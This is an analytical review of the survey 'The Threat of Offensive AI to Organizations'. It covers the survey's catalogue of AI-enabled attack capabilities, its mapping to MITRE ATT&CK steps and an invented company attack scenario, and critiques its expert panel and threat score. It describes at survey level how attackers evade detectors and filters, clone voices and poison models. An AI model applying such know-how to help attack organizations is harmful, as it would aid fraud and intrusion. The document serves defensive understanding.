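# "The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations": Ben-Gurion University's survey of AI-enabled cyberattack

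## What the survey is and what it set out to answer

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (2023), by Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, is a survey of how attackers can use artificial intelligence against companies, hospitals, government agencies and other organizations. Its eleven authors reviewed the research literature, used it to list 32 things AI can do for an attacker, and asked 35 specialists to rate each one. The survey ends with forecasts of how attacks would change over the next few years.

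Yisroel Mirsky, the lead author, is a computer security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Be'er Sheva, Israel. The university lists Mirsky as head of its Offensive AI Research Lab, which is part of its Cyber Security Research Center. The center's director, Yuval Elovici, is also an author, as is Jaidip Kotak of the same university. The other eight worked elsewhere: Ambra Demontis, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio at the University of Cagliari in Italy, Deng Gelei and Liu Yang at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Xiangyu Zhang at Purdue, Wenke Lee at Georgia Tech and Ram Shankar at Microsoft. Several of them wrote about their own specialities. Mirsky and Lee had published a review of deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that convincingly imitate a real person), and Biggio had co-written early papers on how to fool and corrupt machine-learning models. The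 catalogue covers both subjects at length.

"The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations" opens with three questions. How does AI change each step of an attack? Does AI help attackers more than it helps defenders? Which of these threats matter most to organizations today, and how will they affect future attacks?

Mirsky and colleagues put two separate statements to their panel about every step of an attack: that AI serves the attacker better than conventional methods do, and that it serves the attacker better than it serves the defender. They separated the two because AI may improve the attacker's methods at some step while improving the defender's even more. For instance, an intruder's software might use a learned model to choose when to act, but the company can train its own detector on months of records from its own network, which the intruder has never seen.

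### Offensive AI and its two forms

Mirsky and colleagues define offensive AI as "the use or abuse of AI to accomplish a malicious ...". An attacker *uses* AI when a model does part of the attacker's work. In 2019, for example, fraudsters used AI to mimic one chief executive's voice and swindled another out of about $240,000. An attacker *abuses* AI by targeting a model that belongs to the victim. Many companies filter their email with machine learning, software that has learned from examples to recognize malicious messages. An attacker may alter the letters of such a message until the filter classifies it as legitimate.

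Researchers call attacks on models adversarial machine learning. Some attackers corrupt the examples a model is trained on, while others alter the inputs it receives once it is in use. The Offensive AI Research Lab's field is just as broad, covering both deepfakes and attacks on AI systems. In practice, using AI to attack and attacking AI can also overlap. An attacker who cannot inspect a company's detector may build a substitute model, practise against it, and use the successful tricks on the real one.

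The definition's breadth is a drawback because it groups cloned voices with doctored emails, although the defenses against them have little in common. The survey also uses "AI" to cover more than machine learning, including older systems that follow rules written by experts. However, the authors found that the great majority of the offensive techniques in the literature rely on machine learning, so most of the survey focuses on it.

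"The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations" argues mainly that AI reduces the effort of attacking, not that most attacks require it. It acknowledges that people can carry out some of them without AI. It lists three reasons for an attacker to adopt AI: coverage, speed and success. Coverage means that a small group can attack more organizations at once because software does the laborious parts. Speed saves the attacker time and shortens the stay inside the victim's network, which leaves less for the defender to notice. Success covers anything that makes an attack more likely to work, such as a more convincing lie or better camouflage for network traffic. A phishing campaign (deceptive messages sent in bulk) can gain in all three ways if AI writes and sends the messages.

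### An attack from the first step to the last

The survey describes what attackers do using the ATT&CK matrix for enterprises, a public catalogue of attacker behavior that MITRE, an American non-profit organization, compiles from real incidents. MITRE groups the behavior by purpose, such as getting passwords by any method, and calls each purpose a tactic. The survey uses a version of the matrix with 14 tactics and treats them as the steps of an attack.

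Halden Pumps, an invented company, makes industrial pumps and keeps valuable designs on its servers. A criminal group wants to steal the designs and then extort money.

The group begins with *reconnaissance*, collecting the names of Halden's staff and suppliers from public sources. In *resource development* it acquires what the operation will need, such as servers and a web address that resembles a supplier's. It has not yet touched Halden's network. *Initial access* comes when a clerk in the accounts department opens a message that seems to be from the supplier but carries malicious code. The attack reaches *execution* when that code runs on the clerk's laptop.

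A restart or a routine update might now cut off the intruders' access, so they set up a way to keep it (*persistence*). A clerk's account has few permissions, so they look for a way to gain an administrator's (*privilege escalation*). They try to avoid detection throughout (*defense evasion*). They steal account names and passwords (*credential access*) and work out what machines Halden has and where the designs are (*discovery*). They use the stolen passwords to move from the laptop to other machines until they reach the engineering server (*lateral movement*).

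There they gather the drawings they came for (*collection*). Throughout the intrusion, the infected machines have been exchanging messages with a server the group controls (*command and control*). The group copies the drawings out of the network (*exfiltration*), then finally locks the system that schedules Halden's production and demands payment. MITRE calls this last step *impact*, which includes any manipulation, interruption or destruction of the victim's systems and data.

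A real attack may skip steps or take them in a different order. Specialists call an attack an advanced persistent threat when it needs many steps to reach a goal deep inside the network. Other attacks take a single step. A caller with a cloned voice could persuade Halden's accountant to transfer money without any intrusion into the network. Mirsky and colleagues count both kinds, and they include states, criminals, activists, competitors, disgruntled employees and amateurs with borrowed tools among the possible attackers. They expected states to manage things that activists could not, such as networks of infected machines that coordinate themselves, but they thought this gap might shrink as ready-made AI tools spread.

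The idea of a kill chain follows from attacks that take many steps. The attacker has to complete every step, while the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them, preferably an early one. If Halden's mail filter catches the first message, the company loses almost nothing. If its security staff notice the intruders only during lateral movement, they have to find out how many machines are already infected. An attacker therefore wants a chain that is short and hard to see. Command and control is a weak spot because the defender may detect any message to an outside server.

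AI could change this chain at either end or in the middle, but the middle is harder, according to the survey's background chapter. During reconnaissance and resource development, the group works on its own computers, where it can train, test and discard a model for as long as it likes without Halden seeing. A large model is conspicuous inside Halden's network. Moving it in may set off an alarm, and so may the computing power it uses on machines that do not normally work so hard. A small model, or one that sends its observations elsewhere for processing, is a compromise between effect and stealth. The survey's forecasts rely heavily on this reasoning, which assumes that the model has to either run on the victim's machines or send a lot of traffic out of them.

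The survey's main diagram links each capability to every step that it directly helps an attacker achieve. All 14 steps have links. This only partly answers the survey's first question, because a link shows that AI can help with a step, based on a published paper or a reported case, but not how often attackers use it or how much they gain. The panel's ratings were meant to indicate the relative importance of these threats.

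The choice of matrix also limited the survey's scope. MITRE publishes separate matrices for mobile devices and for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery, and "The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations" acknowledges that it leaves out a few tactics peculiar to industrial systems. At Halden, the survey would cover the office network but not everything on the factory floor. The enterprise matrix has since changed. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, the organization split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth (hiding one's actions) and defense impairment (breaking the tools that defenders rely on), bringing the total to 15. The total was the same in October, when the matrix also gained new techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. The seventh step in the survey's diagram therefore corresponds to two tactics in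 the current matrix.

### The gap in earlier work

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* names two earlier works on the dangers of offensive AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) warned that people could use AI for unethical and criminal ends, and gave examples from various domains. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) reported on a workshop that tried to identify the most serious criminal threats from AI. The survey's preprint (Mirsky, Demontis et al., 2021) objected that both works concerned society as a whole and not organizations and their networks.

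The difference matters in practice to a security manager at Halden. A list of AI crimes ranked by their danger to society may help a legislator, but it does not show where in an intrusion AI would have an effect, or where to add the next defense. Mirsky and colleagues took the criticism further in the journal version. They wrote that the earlier analyses had offered only examples and a possible ranking of risks, whereas their own study followed the standard method for identifying attacks on organizations, by which they meant the ATT&CK steps.

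The researchers' own account of what was new is fair about the subject matter. Their method, however, owed more to the 2020 workshop than the criticism suggests. A footnote in the journal version credits that work as the basis for the four qualities that their panel rated. The study added a focus on organizations, a link to the steps of an intrusion and a much longer list of techniques.

Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2020 poll by the market research firm Forrester, in which 49% of 102 cybersecurity organizations expected offensive AI techniques to appear within twelve months. They also cite a 2021 survey of business leaders from 309 organizations, 96% of whom said they were already investing in protection against AI-powered attacks. These figures measure expectation and spending, not whether the attacks were happening. Companies were buying protection before anyone had established which threats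 deserved it, which helps explain why Mirsky and colleagues wanted to help organizations set priorities.

### Two versions of the text

The preprint went online on 30 June 2021 with ten authors, in the page layout of the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*. Pintor joined for the revision. The peer-reviewed article by Mirsky and colleagues appeared in volume 124 of *Computers & Security*, online in late 2022 and with a formal date of 1 January 2023. The figures differ enough between the two versions that a citation should specify the version. Mirsky and colleagues call a capability "significant" if its threat score, which they computed from the panel's ratings, is above 1.

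| | 2021 preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 June 2021 | Online late 2022, dated 1 January 2023 |
| Panel members | 22 | 35 |
| Capabilities in the catalogue | 33 | 32 |
| Capabilities judged significant | 24 in the summary of findings; 23 (72%) in the results | 19 (60%) |

The preprint contradicts itself on the last line. Its figure of 72% matches 23 out of 32 capabilities, not 33, and its ranking chart shows 32. The survey apparently catalogued one more capability than it scored. This doesn't explain the figure of 24, so 23 is the safer number to quote.

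The panel seems to have grown between the versions, since the journal article's acknowledgements list every participant named in the preprint's and five more. With the larger panel, the share of significant threats fell from nearly three quarters to three fifths. One file in the University of Cagliari's repository, *SoK* (2023), by Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, is labelled on its cover page as the final manuscript of the journal article, but it contains the older text, with 22 panel members and 33 capabilities.

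Both versions were written before ChatGPT made language models widely available. The repository's copy of the revised manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the panel had given its ratings before then. The survey covers machine-written emails and chatbots that keep up a conversation with a victim, but its main text names no large language model. Its introductory example of software that generates content is the generative adversarial network, a design from the previous decade in which one model produces imitations and another rates how realistic they are.

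## The catalogue of attack capabilities

Five academic workgroups compiled the catalogue. Mirsky and colleagues assigned each group the ATT&CK steps that matched its expertise, and asked how attackers had used AI in those steps and how they could use it. The groups then checked one another's work for mistakes and omissions.

"The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations" draws on 225 papers in English, published since 1999. It covers peer-reviewed work on cybersecurity and AI, along with AI preprints, because new AI results often appear first as preprints. The search terms were variations of "AI" and "machine learning". The survey omits the names of the databases searched and the number of papers rejected, so another team could not repeat the selection exactly.

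"The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations" groups papers into capabilities by what each paper would let an attacker do, such as guess passwords or disguise malware. It then arranges the capabilities in seven categories according to the attacker's main purpose. Finally, the authors compared the list with cases from the news and from MITRE to find any capabilities they had missed. This check could add capabilities that criminals had used but researchers had overlooked. It evidently did not remove capabilities that no attacker was known to have used, since several of those remain.

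### Motives, tools and bots

The three motives (coverage, speed and success) also come from the literature. Mirsky and colleagues inferred them from what the techniques offer, not from evidence about how attackers choose their methods. Success is broader than coverage or speed and applies to almost every entry in the catalogue, including hiding traffic, finding people who are easy to deceive, planning an attack and keeping control of infected machines.

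A capability can be a tool or a bot. An AI-based tool does one job for a human attacker, such as imitating a voice, and is usually a machine-learning model. An AI-driven bot carries out at least one whole step of an attack without human help, or coordinates with other bots. The evidence for tools was much better, because criminals had already used voice cloning, while the survey's examples of cooperating bots came from research papers. The authors wrote that AI was not yet mature enough for attacks without human supervision.

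### The seven categories

The table briefly explains each of the 33 labels in the survey's main figure. "OSINT" is open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. "HIDS" is an intrusion detection system that monitors a single machine (the host), and "NIDS" is one that monitors a network.

| Category | Capability | What AI does for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Attack adaptation | Fits malware to an unfamiliar machine or recognizes the intended victim |
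| | Attack coordination | Lets infected machines choose targets and timing together |
| | Next-hop targeting | Picks the next machine to attack inside a network |
| | Phishing campaigns | Runs deceptive messages or calls in bulk |
| | Point-of-entry detection | Picks the weakest organization or the best way in |
| | Record tampering | Alters scans, footage or financial records convincingly |
| Campaign resilience | Campaign planning | Weighs which tools and servers to prepare |
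| | Malware obfuscation | Disguises what malicious code does |
| | Persistent backdoors | Keeps several ways in and reinfects cleaned machines |
| | Virtualization detection | Recognizes the artificial environments in which analysts test malware |
| Credential theft | Biometric spoofing | Fools fingerprint, face or voice checks |
| | Cache mining | Finds login details in stored data and logs |
| | Implicit key logging | Infers what someone types from sound, motion or video |
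| | Password guessing | Learns from leaked passwords what people tend to choose |
| | Side-channel mining | Extracts secrets from timing, power use and similar signals |
| Exploit development | Reverse engineering | Helps work out how finished software functions |
| | Vulnerability detection | Finds flaws that an attacker could exploit |
| Information gathering | Mining OSINT | Collects and condenses public information |
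| | Model theft | Copies a victim's AI model or infers its training data |
| | Spying | Turns recordings and sensor data into usable information |
| Social engineering | Impersonation | Imitates a real person's face or voice |
| | Persona building | Creates and maintains fake online profiles |
| | Spear phishing | Tailors a message or call to one victim |
| | Target selection | Finds employees who are easy to deceive or recruit |
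| | Tracking | Follows employees' activities and locations |
| Stealth | Covering tracks | Finds and removes suspicious log entries |
| | Evading HIDS | Gets malware past the detector on a machine |
| | Evading NIDS | Makes network traffic look harmless |
| | Evading insider detection | Makes a stolen account behave like its owner's |
| | Evading email filter | Gets malicious messages classified as legitimate |
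| | Exfiltration | Hides stolen data on its way out |
| | Propagation | Spreads by routes where detection is less likely |
| | Scanning | Probes machines in a way that resembles normal traffic |

**Automation.** At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, IBM researchers demonstrated attack adaptation by showing how malware could use a neural network to recognize its victim by face, voice or other attributes, and activate only then. In a laboratory demonstration of record tampering, researchers altered medical scans well enough to deceive human observers. Their software could work at the victim's site without an operator.

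Attack coordination is more speculative. It relies on swarm intelligence, in which many programs coordinate without a central controller. Such malware would need to send fewer messages to an outside server, and those messages can reveal an intruder. The survey cites a 2018 discussion of swarm malware by Zelinka and colleagues, which it calls hypothetical, and a 2019 proposal by Truong, Zelinka and Senkerik that adds a neural network to trigger the attack.

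**Campaign resilience** capabilities keep an attacker's tools and access working for longer. DeepObfusCode, a research system, uses a neural network to turn a program into unreadable code that still does the same thing. An attacker could use it to hide the purpose of malware and reuse that malware against other victims. For campaign planning, the survey only suggests that attackers could use existing cost-benefit analysis software to decide which tools to develop.

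**Credential theft.** Researchers trained a generative adversarial network on leaked passwords to generate likely guesses. Others found that similar models did not work well on Russian passwords, so results for one group of users may not hold for another. Personal details about the user can improve the guesses, because people often build passwords from dates and similar facts. Researchers have also spoofed biometrics in the laboratory, including with artificial fingerprints that, according to Mirsky and colleagues, can get past nearly any scanner that reads only part of a finger.

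**Exploit development** has just two capabilities but a large research literature. One way to find vulnerabilities is fuzzing, in which software feeds a program unusual inputs until one makes it fail. Machine learning can direct the inputs so that they reach faulty code sooner. This research also has a defensive use, since a company can search its own products in the same way. Mirsky and colleagues give vulnerability detection as an example of a defensive technology that attackers can repurpose.

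**Information gathering.** Model theft usually means sending a model many queries and building a copy from the answers. The copy may be commercially valuable and useful for practice. Researchers have done this in experiments, but it requires a victim with a model worth copying, which Halden may not have. Spying is relevant to more companies. For instance, researchers have recovered transcripts from encrypted voice calls by analyzing the traffic.

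**Social engineering.** The catalogue's clearest example of a real crime, the 2019 voice-cloning fraud, is in this category. The survey, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, lists it under spear phishing because the callers imitated someone the victim trusted. The survey's journal version also mentions a $35 million bank theft in which criminals cloned a company director's voice, and a 2022 FBI warning about deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs. All three involve impersonation, and none shows that criminals were using AI for the category's other entries, such as choosing the employees easiest to deceive.

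**Stealth.** In a 2018 experiment, Rigaki and Garcia adapted malware's traffic to resemble Facebook chat. Other researchers got malicious files past detectors by adding bytes or code that did not change what the malware did. The survey's real-world example of hidden traffic is HAMMERTOSS, a Russian group's malware that the security company FireEye described in 2015. It operated only during office hours in the relevant time zone, following fixed rules without machine learning. An attacker who can blend in this easily has little reason to use a learned model unless it offers much more.

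### Impersonation across the attack steps

Impersonation can help an attacker long before and long after the fake call. Suppose criminals want to imitate Halden's finance director. During reconnaissance, they look for recordings of the director and find out which employees would trust the voice. They then prepare the fake during resource development. Mirsky and colleagues cite research that cloned a voice from seconds of audio and animated a face from a few images, although high-quality fakes still needed much more material.

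A phone call in a cloned voice can give an attacker initial access, because an employee who believes the director is calling may open a file or reveal a password. The fake may not have to be perfect, since people under pressure can overlook flaws, especially on the phone. A cloned voice can also fool a system that identifies people by their speech, which makes it useful for credential access.

Once inside, the criminals might collect recordings of other employees and of customers. The preprint by Mirsky and colleagues lists these recordings as something an attacker may want to steal, because they help make deepfakes more convincing. The criminals could then use the recordings for their next impersonation. At the impact step, they could use a deepfake for blackmail or defamation.

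But a fraud like the one in 2019 needs no intrusion, so requiring employees to confirm large payments through a second channel would protect Halden better than network monitoring.

### The count and the questionnaire

The preprint and the journal version cover the same capabilities, although the stated number fell by one. The main figure has the same 33 labels in both versions, but a note inside it gives the number as 31. The literature review has 32 headings in both, because propagation and scanning share one.

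The questionnaire given to the panel also has 32 items, but they are not the same 32. It omits record tampering and campaign planning, combines the evasion of host and network detectors into one item, and adds information sharing among bots and the generation of web domain names. These changes reduce the original 33 labels to 32 items.

The review already mentions both added items, information sharing under attack coordination and domain-name generation under the evasion of network detectors. The panel thus rated two details as if they were full capabilities, but gave no score to record tampering, which has its own heading and laboratory evidence. This omission is awkward because the authors single out record tampering in their forecasts as a likely area of growth.

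Mirsky and colleagues write that 19 of the 32 capabilities are significant threats. The 32 capabilities are the items scored in the questionnaire, and the catalogue does not include all of them.

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) repeats the older count of 33 capabilities. It names only six of the seven categories, omitting social engineering, although the same passage reports that the experts considered impersonation the biggest threat.

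### What the catalogue counts as a capability

Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. A deepfake call to an accountant is both impersonation and spear phishing, and if software makes thousands of such calls, it is also a phishing campaign. Next-hop targeting and propagation both concern how an intruder chooses a route through a network, and the review suggests the same planning methods for each. The capabilities also differ greatly in scope. Spear phishing can be an entire attack, whereas cache mining is one narrow way to find login details. The number of entries in a category is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Stealth has eight entries and exploit development has two, partly because the review divides some subjects more finely than others.

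The entry requirement is a more serious problem. Each capability had to be supported by published research that an attacker could use, but that research did not have to concern attacks. For evading insider detection, the review cites only a 2020 technical disclosure by Sutro on a defensive use of machine learning, finding anomalies in access permissions. The authors reason that an attacker could instead use a model of normal behavior to make a stolen account look normal. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker basis than a fraud that has already happened, and the catalogue gives both the same standing.

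The amount of research on a capability is not good evidence that attackers use it. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* describes four of the automation capabilities as well covered by research: attack adaptation, attack coordination, next-hop targeting and point-of-entry detection. Yet the survey had to cite hypothetical malware for one of these, attack coordination. Mirsky and colleagues did recognize that some capabilities might be impractical, and gave this as their reason for consulting a panel.

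The catalogue's 33 labels also omit poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, although Mirsky and colleagues mention it first among their examples of new threats to organizations and several of them know the subject well. The review discusses poisoning only as a way to get past email filters, and it places related attacks on intrusion detectors under covering tracks. Sabotage of the model inside a company's own product would fit neither heading, and the panel had no item on which to rate that threat.

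The omission of industrial control systems also affects the catalogue. For instance, the catalogue includes work on decoding vehicles' internal data traffic, but only as an example of reverse engineering.

### Later catalogues

Girhepuje, Verma and Raina (2024), in *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity*, kept much of this structure. They separate attacks that use AI from attacks against AI, and organize part of their account by the ATT&CK steps. They add threats from large language models, which have since changed several capabilities in the 2023 catalogue, and discuss the consequences for different sectors.

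Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, distinguish more firmly between attacks on AI systems, which they call "adversarial AI", and the use of AI as a means of attack, which they call "offensive AI". They then examine how the two interact. Their narrower definition of offensive AI avoids the drawback of the 2023 survey's broad one.

Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) made the biggest change in method in *SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI*. "SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a paper that organizes existing research. They analyzed 95 research papers and 38 briefings from security conferences such as Black Hat, and added the views of 12 experts and 549 other people of varied backgrounds. They considered harm to people as well as to systems, so their list includes invasions of privacy and attacks on society, which the ATT&CK matrix does not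 cover. It also includes some work on industrial control systems.

They applied the same checklist to every source, noting, among other things, whether the work targets people or systems, weighs the costs and benefits of using AI, and compares the AI method with an alternative. For technical papers that attack systems, they also noted whether the systems were real or "toy" ones. Most of those papers used toy systems. Readers of the 2023 catalogue have to look up each cited paper to find out which kind it used.

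## The expert panel and the threat score

The panel that rated the capabilities had 22 members in 2021, half of them academics and half from companies and government agencies. The journal version's panel had 35 members, with 16 academics (eight professors and eight research scientists) and 19 people from industry and government. All 35 had at least two years' experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their employers included Google, IBM, Airbus and MITRE.

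The members took 30 to 60 minutes to fill in an online form. They first read about how offensive AI threatens organizations, and they saw at least one example of each capability before rating it. Examples make a label like "cache mining" easier to judge, but an introduction about the dangers of AI may push the ratings up. Mirsky and colleagues say the form had 204 questions, but the questionnaire in their appendix has only 156. It asks for four ratings for each of 32 items, which differ slightly from the catalogue's entries, and two for each of the 14 attack steps. Even with 156 questions, a member who finished in half an hour averaged less than 12 seconds on each.

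The four ratings ran from 1 (low) to 7 (high):

- **Harm (H)** is the damage an attacker with AI can do, including the effort of dealing with the attack.
- **Profit (P)** is what the attacker gains by using AI instead of other methods, assuming that the AI tool already exists.
- **Achievability (A)** is how easily the attacker can build, train and deploy the AI, taking cost into account.
- **Defeatability (D)** is how easily the defender can detect or prevent the attack. A high rating here is bad for the attacker.

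These definitions overlap. On the form, harm included "evasion" and "defense effort", so the difficulty of detecting an attack could count twice, through high harm and through low defeatability. Only profit measures the difference AI makes, so an attack that is ruinous without AI can get a high harm rating even if AI adds little to it.

### How the score works

Mirsky and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then average profit and achievability to get the attacker's motivation, M. They reason that a large gain may tempt some attackers even if the AI is hard to build, and that an easy tool may tempt some even if the gain is small. They divide motivation by defeatability to get what they call risk, R, and multiply that by harm to get the threat score, T:

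T = H × ((P + A) / 2) / D

For a significant threat, with T above 1, H × M is larger than D. Since neither H nor M can exceed 1, the harm (H) and the attacker's motivation (M) must each be larger than the defender's ability to stop the attack (D). These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If H and M are both 0.5 and D is 0.4, T is only about 0.63.

The survey does not specify how it rescaled the ratings, and the choice of method can determine whether a capability counts as significant. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 turns the lowest rating into 0 and the highest into 1. Dividing by 7 also keeps every rating between 0 and 1, but turns the lowest into 0.14. The table applies both methods to a hypothetical capability.

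| | Rating | (rating − 1) / 6 | rating / 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, H | 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Profit, P | 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Achievability, A | 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Defeatability, D | 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Motivation, M | | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Risk, R | | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| **Threat score, T** | | **1.17** | **0.96** |

The same four ratings produce a significant threat under one rescaling method and not under the other. The survey also does not specify whether the researchers averaged the panel's ratings before applying the formula or calculated a score for each member and then averaged the scores, a choice that also matters. With the first rescaling method, calculating a score for a member who rated defeatability as 1 would have meant dividing by zero.

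Because the formula divides by D, it is very sensitive to that rating. If the imaginary capability's defeatability rises from 2 to 3, T falls by half under the first method and by a third under the second. Raising its profit from 5 to 6 changes T by less than 15% under either method. Defeatability is also hard to judge for attacks that few defenders have faced.

The score can rank capabilities, but a security manager at Halden could not use it to estimate how often to expect an attack. Mirsky and colleagues write that risk can also be viewed as the likelihood that an attack will occur or succeed, but a likelihood cannot be greater than 1. R is 3.5 or 2.25 in the example, and it must be above 1 for every significant threat because H is at most 1.

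### The rankings

Impersonation ranked first among the journal version's 19 significant threats, followed by spear phishing, phishing campaigns and persona building, all ways of deceiving people. Phishing campaigns ranked high even though the panel thought them relatively easy to defeat. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that AI can increase both the number and the quality of the messages, so some would get through even if 99% failed.

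Social engineering was also the top category, ahead of information gathering and exploit development. Academics gave all seven categories an average score above 1. Members from industry and government, whom the survey calls "industry", put stealth, credential theft and campaign resilience below that line. The two groups' top tens changed considerably between the versions:

| Rank | Industry, 2021 | Industry, journal | Academia, 2021 | Academia, journal |
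|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse engineering | Impersonation | Biometric spoofing | Impersonation |
| 2 | Impersonation | Spear phishing | Impersonation | Biometric spoofing |
| 3 | Model theft | Phishing campaigns | Spear phishing | Target selection |
| 4 | Spear phishing | Persona building | Model theft | Spear phishing |
| 5 | Persona building | Vulnerability detection | Mining OSINT | Mining OSINT |
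| 6 | Phishing campaigns | Reverse engineering | Spying | Vulnerability detection |
| 7 | Information sharing | Evading HIDS and NIDS | Target selection | Spying |
| 8 | Malware obfuscation | Mining OSINT | Side-channel mining | Persona building |
| 9 | Vulnerability detection | Password guessing | Attack coordination | Phishing campaigns |
| 10 | Password guessing | Attack adaptation | Attack adaptation | Model theft |

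In both versions, academics and industry disagree most clearly about biometric spoofing. Academics ranked it first in the earlier version and second in the later one, while industry left it out of its top ten both times. Mirsky and colleagues think academics worry about it because biometric systems rely almost entirely on machine learning, whose flaws they know well. Industry may be less concerned, they suggest, because companies may not use biometrics much and physical break-ins are not among their main security problems. They also suggest that industry concentrates on present threats and academia on potential ones. These explanations are plausible, but the questionnaire in the appendix collected only ratings, without the reasons behind them.

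The small panel probably caused some of the disagreement between the two groups in 2021. Their top tens shared only three capabilities then, but six in the journal version. Reverse engineering fell from first to sixth on industry's list, and model theft fell from third to outside the top ten. The number of significant threats also dropped, from 23 to 19. If adding 13 people can change the results this much, a difference of a few places means little. Impersonation's ranking was more stable, with both groups placing it first or second in both versions.

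### Old statements in the new text

Mirsky and colleagues updated the lists and the ranking chart for the journal version, but left several statements from 2021 in the text around them:

- The text puts model theft among the top three threats overall. The chart puts it eighth.
- The text calls biometric spoofing the fourth-highest threat. The chart puts it sixth.
- The text names scanning and cache mining as the least significant threats. The chart puts propagation and covering tracks below them.

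All three statements match the ranking in the 2021 preprint by Mirsky and colleagues. Another chart, of each capability's average ratings, still lists the capabilities in their 2021 order, although it is captioned as sorted by threat score. The ranking chart is the safer source for the larger panel. Both it and the journal version's updated summary of findings put the evasion of intrusion detectors 12th, up from 22nd in the preprint's chart.

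The account of industry's main worry is also out of date. The top four threats on industry's list all involve deception, but the journal version's introduction says industry members are most concerned about the theft of intellectual property and the detection of flaws in their software. The summary of findings comes closer by naming reverse engineering as industry's top concern after social engineering, though vulnerability detection ranks one place higher. Across the whole panel, reverse engineering ranked only 17th. A company that relied on the introduction might spend money on protecting its code before training its accountants to check unusual payment requests.

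### Ratings by attack step

The panel also rated the survey's two statements about each attack step on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Members thought AI improved on conventional methods most clearly in the first three steps (reconnaissance, resource development and initial access), which attackers can prepare away from the victim's network.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which breaks attacks down by ATT&CK step, also predicts that AI will help with reconnaissance and resource development. The paper adds that in some attacks these steps arguably cannot fail. AI improves the quality of what they produce, so its effect shows up later, for example in malware more likely to get past antivirus software. Halden cannot stop criminals from reading about its suppliers, but it may notice the result when a very convincing message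 reaches the clerk.

On the second statement, the panel thought AI helped attackers somewhat more than defenders at most steps. They thought it helped defenders more in detecting execution, persistence and privilege escalation, where a company benefits from knowing its own network. The defenders' advantage was small, as the chart's scale goes no lower than −0.5. The standard deviations, which measure how much members disagreed, run from roughly 1.2 to 1.8 points, so a few different members could have reversed some of these results.

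The ratings for defense evasion are hard to reconcile with the threat scores. Mirsky and colleagues report that AI gives attackers a considerable advantage in evading defenses, since defenders have no good way to prevent adversarial machine learning. But the same panel gave stealth the lowest threat score of any category. The two results measure different things, since only the threat score includes harm. Even so, the panel also considered the evasion of intrusion detectors the second most defeatable capability. A reader could use this survey to argue either that AI makes intruders much harder to detect or that this is a minor concern.

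### How far to trust the sample

The panel was not a random sample of experts. The journal version lists 24 of the members' employers, and six of those employers are also affiliations of the survey's authors: Microsoft, Purdue, Georgia Tech, Nanyang Technological University, the University of Cagliari and the security company Pluribus One. Colleagues often share research interests, so the panel may have overrated the authors' own subjects.

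In the preprint, Mirsky and colleagues calculated a margin of error of about 20%, at a confidence level of 95%, by assuming that 100,000 people were qualified to take part. That figure would be right for a yes-or-no question put to 22 people chosen at random, but these people were not chosen at random, and a threat score combines four ratings on a seven-point scale. The journal version omits the figure. The standard formula would have given about 17% for 35 people, with the same problems.

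Their defense is that people who know both AI and cybersecurity are busy and hard to reach, and that such a diverse panel still gives meaningful insights. This is reasonable, particularly since their claim for the results also became more modest. The preprint presented them as a fair view of "the subject matter", while the journal version presents them as insights into the opinions and concerns of academia and industry. Impersonation's first-place ranking also has some outside support. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* compares it with a separate study of professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. That study highlighted the potential of machine learning for phishing.

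A small panel can also produce better estimates if the researchers question it differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and make estimates, which the researchers then combine. Each expert gives a best guess and a range around it, in a format meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts estimate quantities such as the size of a ransom. Researchers could later compare these estimates with real cases, which they can't do with a harm rating of 5.

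### "Graph of Effort"

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, estimate how much effort an attacker would need to use AI against a particular software flaw, without polling anyone. Their method divides an attack into four steps: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious package), delivery and exploitation. For each step, an analyst works through up to three yes-or-no questions:

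1. Are there ready-to-use AI tools for this step? If so, the score is 0.
2. If not, are there datasets or training setups for building a suitable model? If so, the score is 1.
3. If not, can the attacker generate training data automatically? If so, the score is 2; otherwise it is 3.

A flaw's overall score is the lowest of its step scores, on the reasoning that AI exposes the whole flaw if it makes one step easy. A low score is therefore a warning, unlike in the 2023 survey. The analyst can skip steps that do not apply. The method assumes an attacker with unlimited skill and resources but little time, because the software's maker will want to fix the flaw quickly.

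Mehra and colleagues assess two real flaws. One is in the login page of a service-desk program and lets outsiders tamper with database queries. The researchers found no AI tool for locating companies that use the program, but an attacker could automatically gather data to train one, so reconnaissance scores 2. Language models can help prepare and send the malicious request, so weaponization and delivery score 0, and the flaw's overall score is also 0. The other flaw lets someone with local access to a Juniper network switch interrupt its traffic. Finding a victim takes inside knowledge that AI cannot easily supply, so this step scores 3. The researchers skip the remaining steps and give the flaw an overall score of 3.

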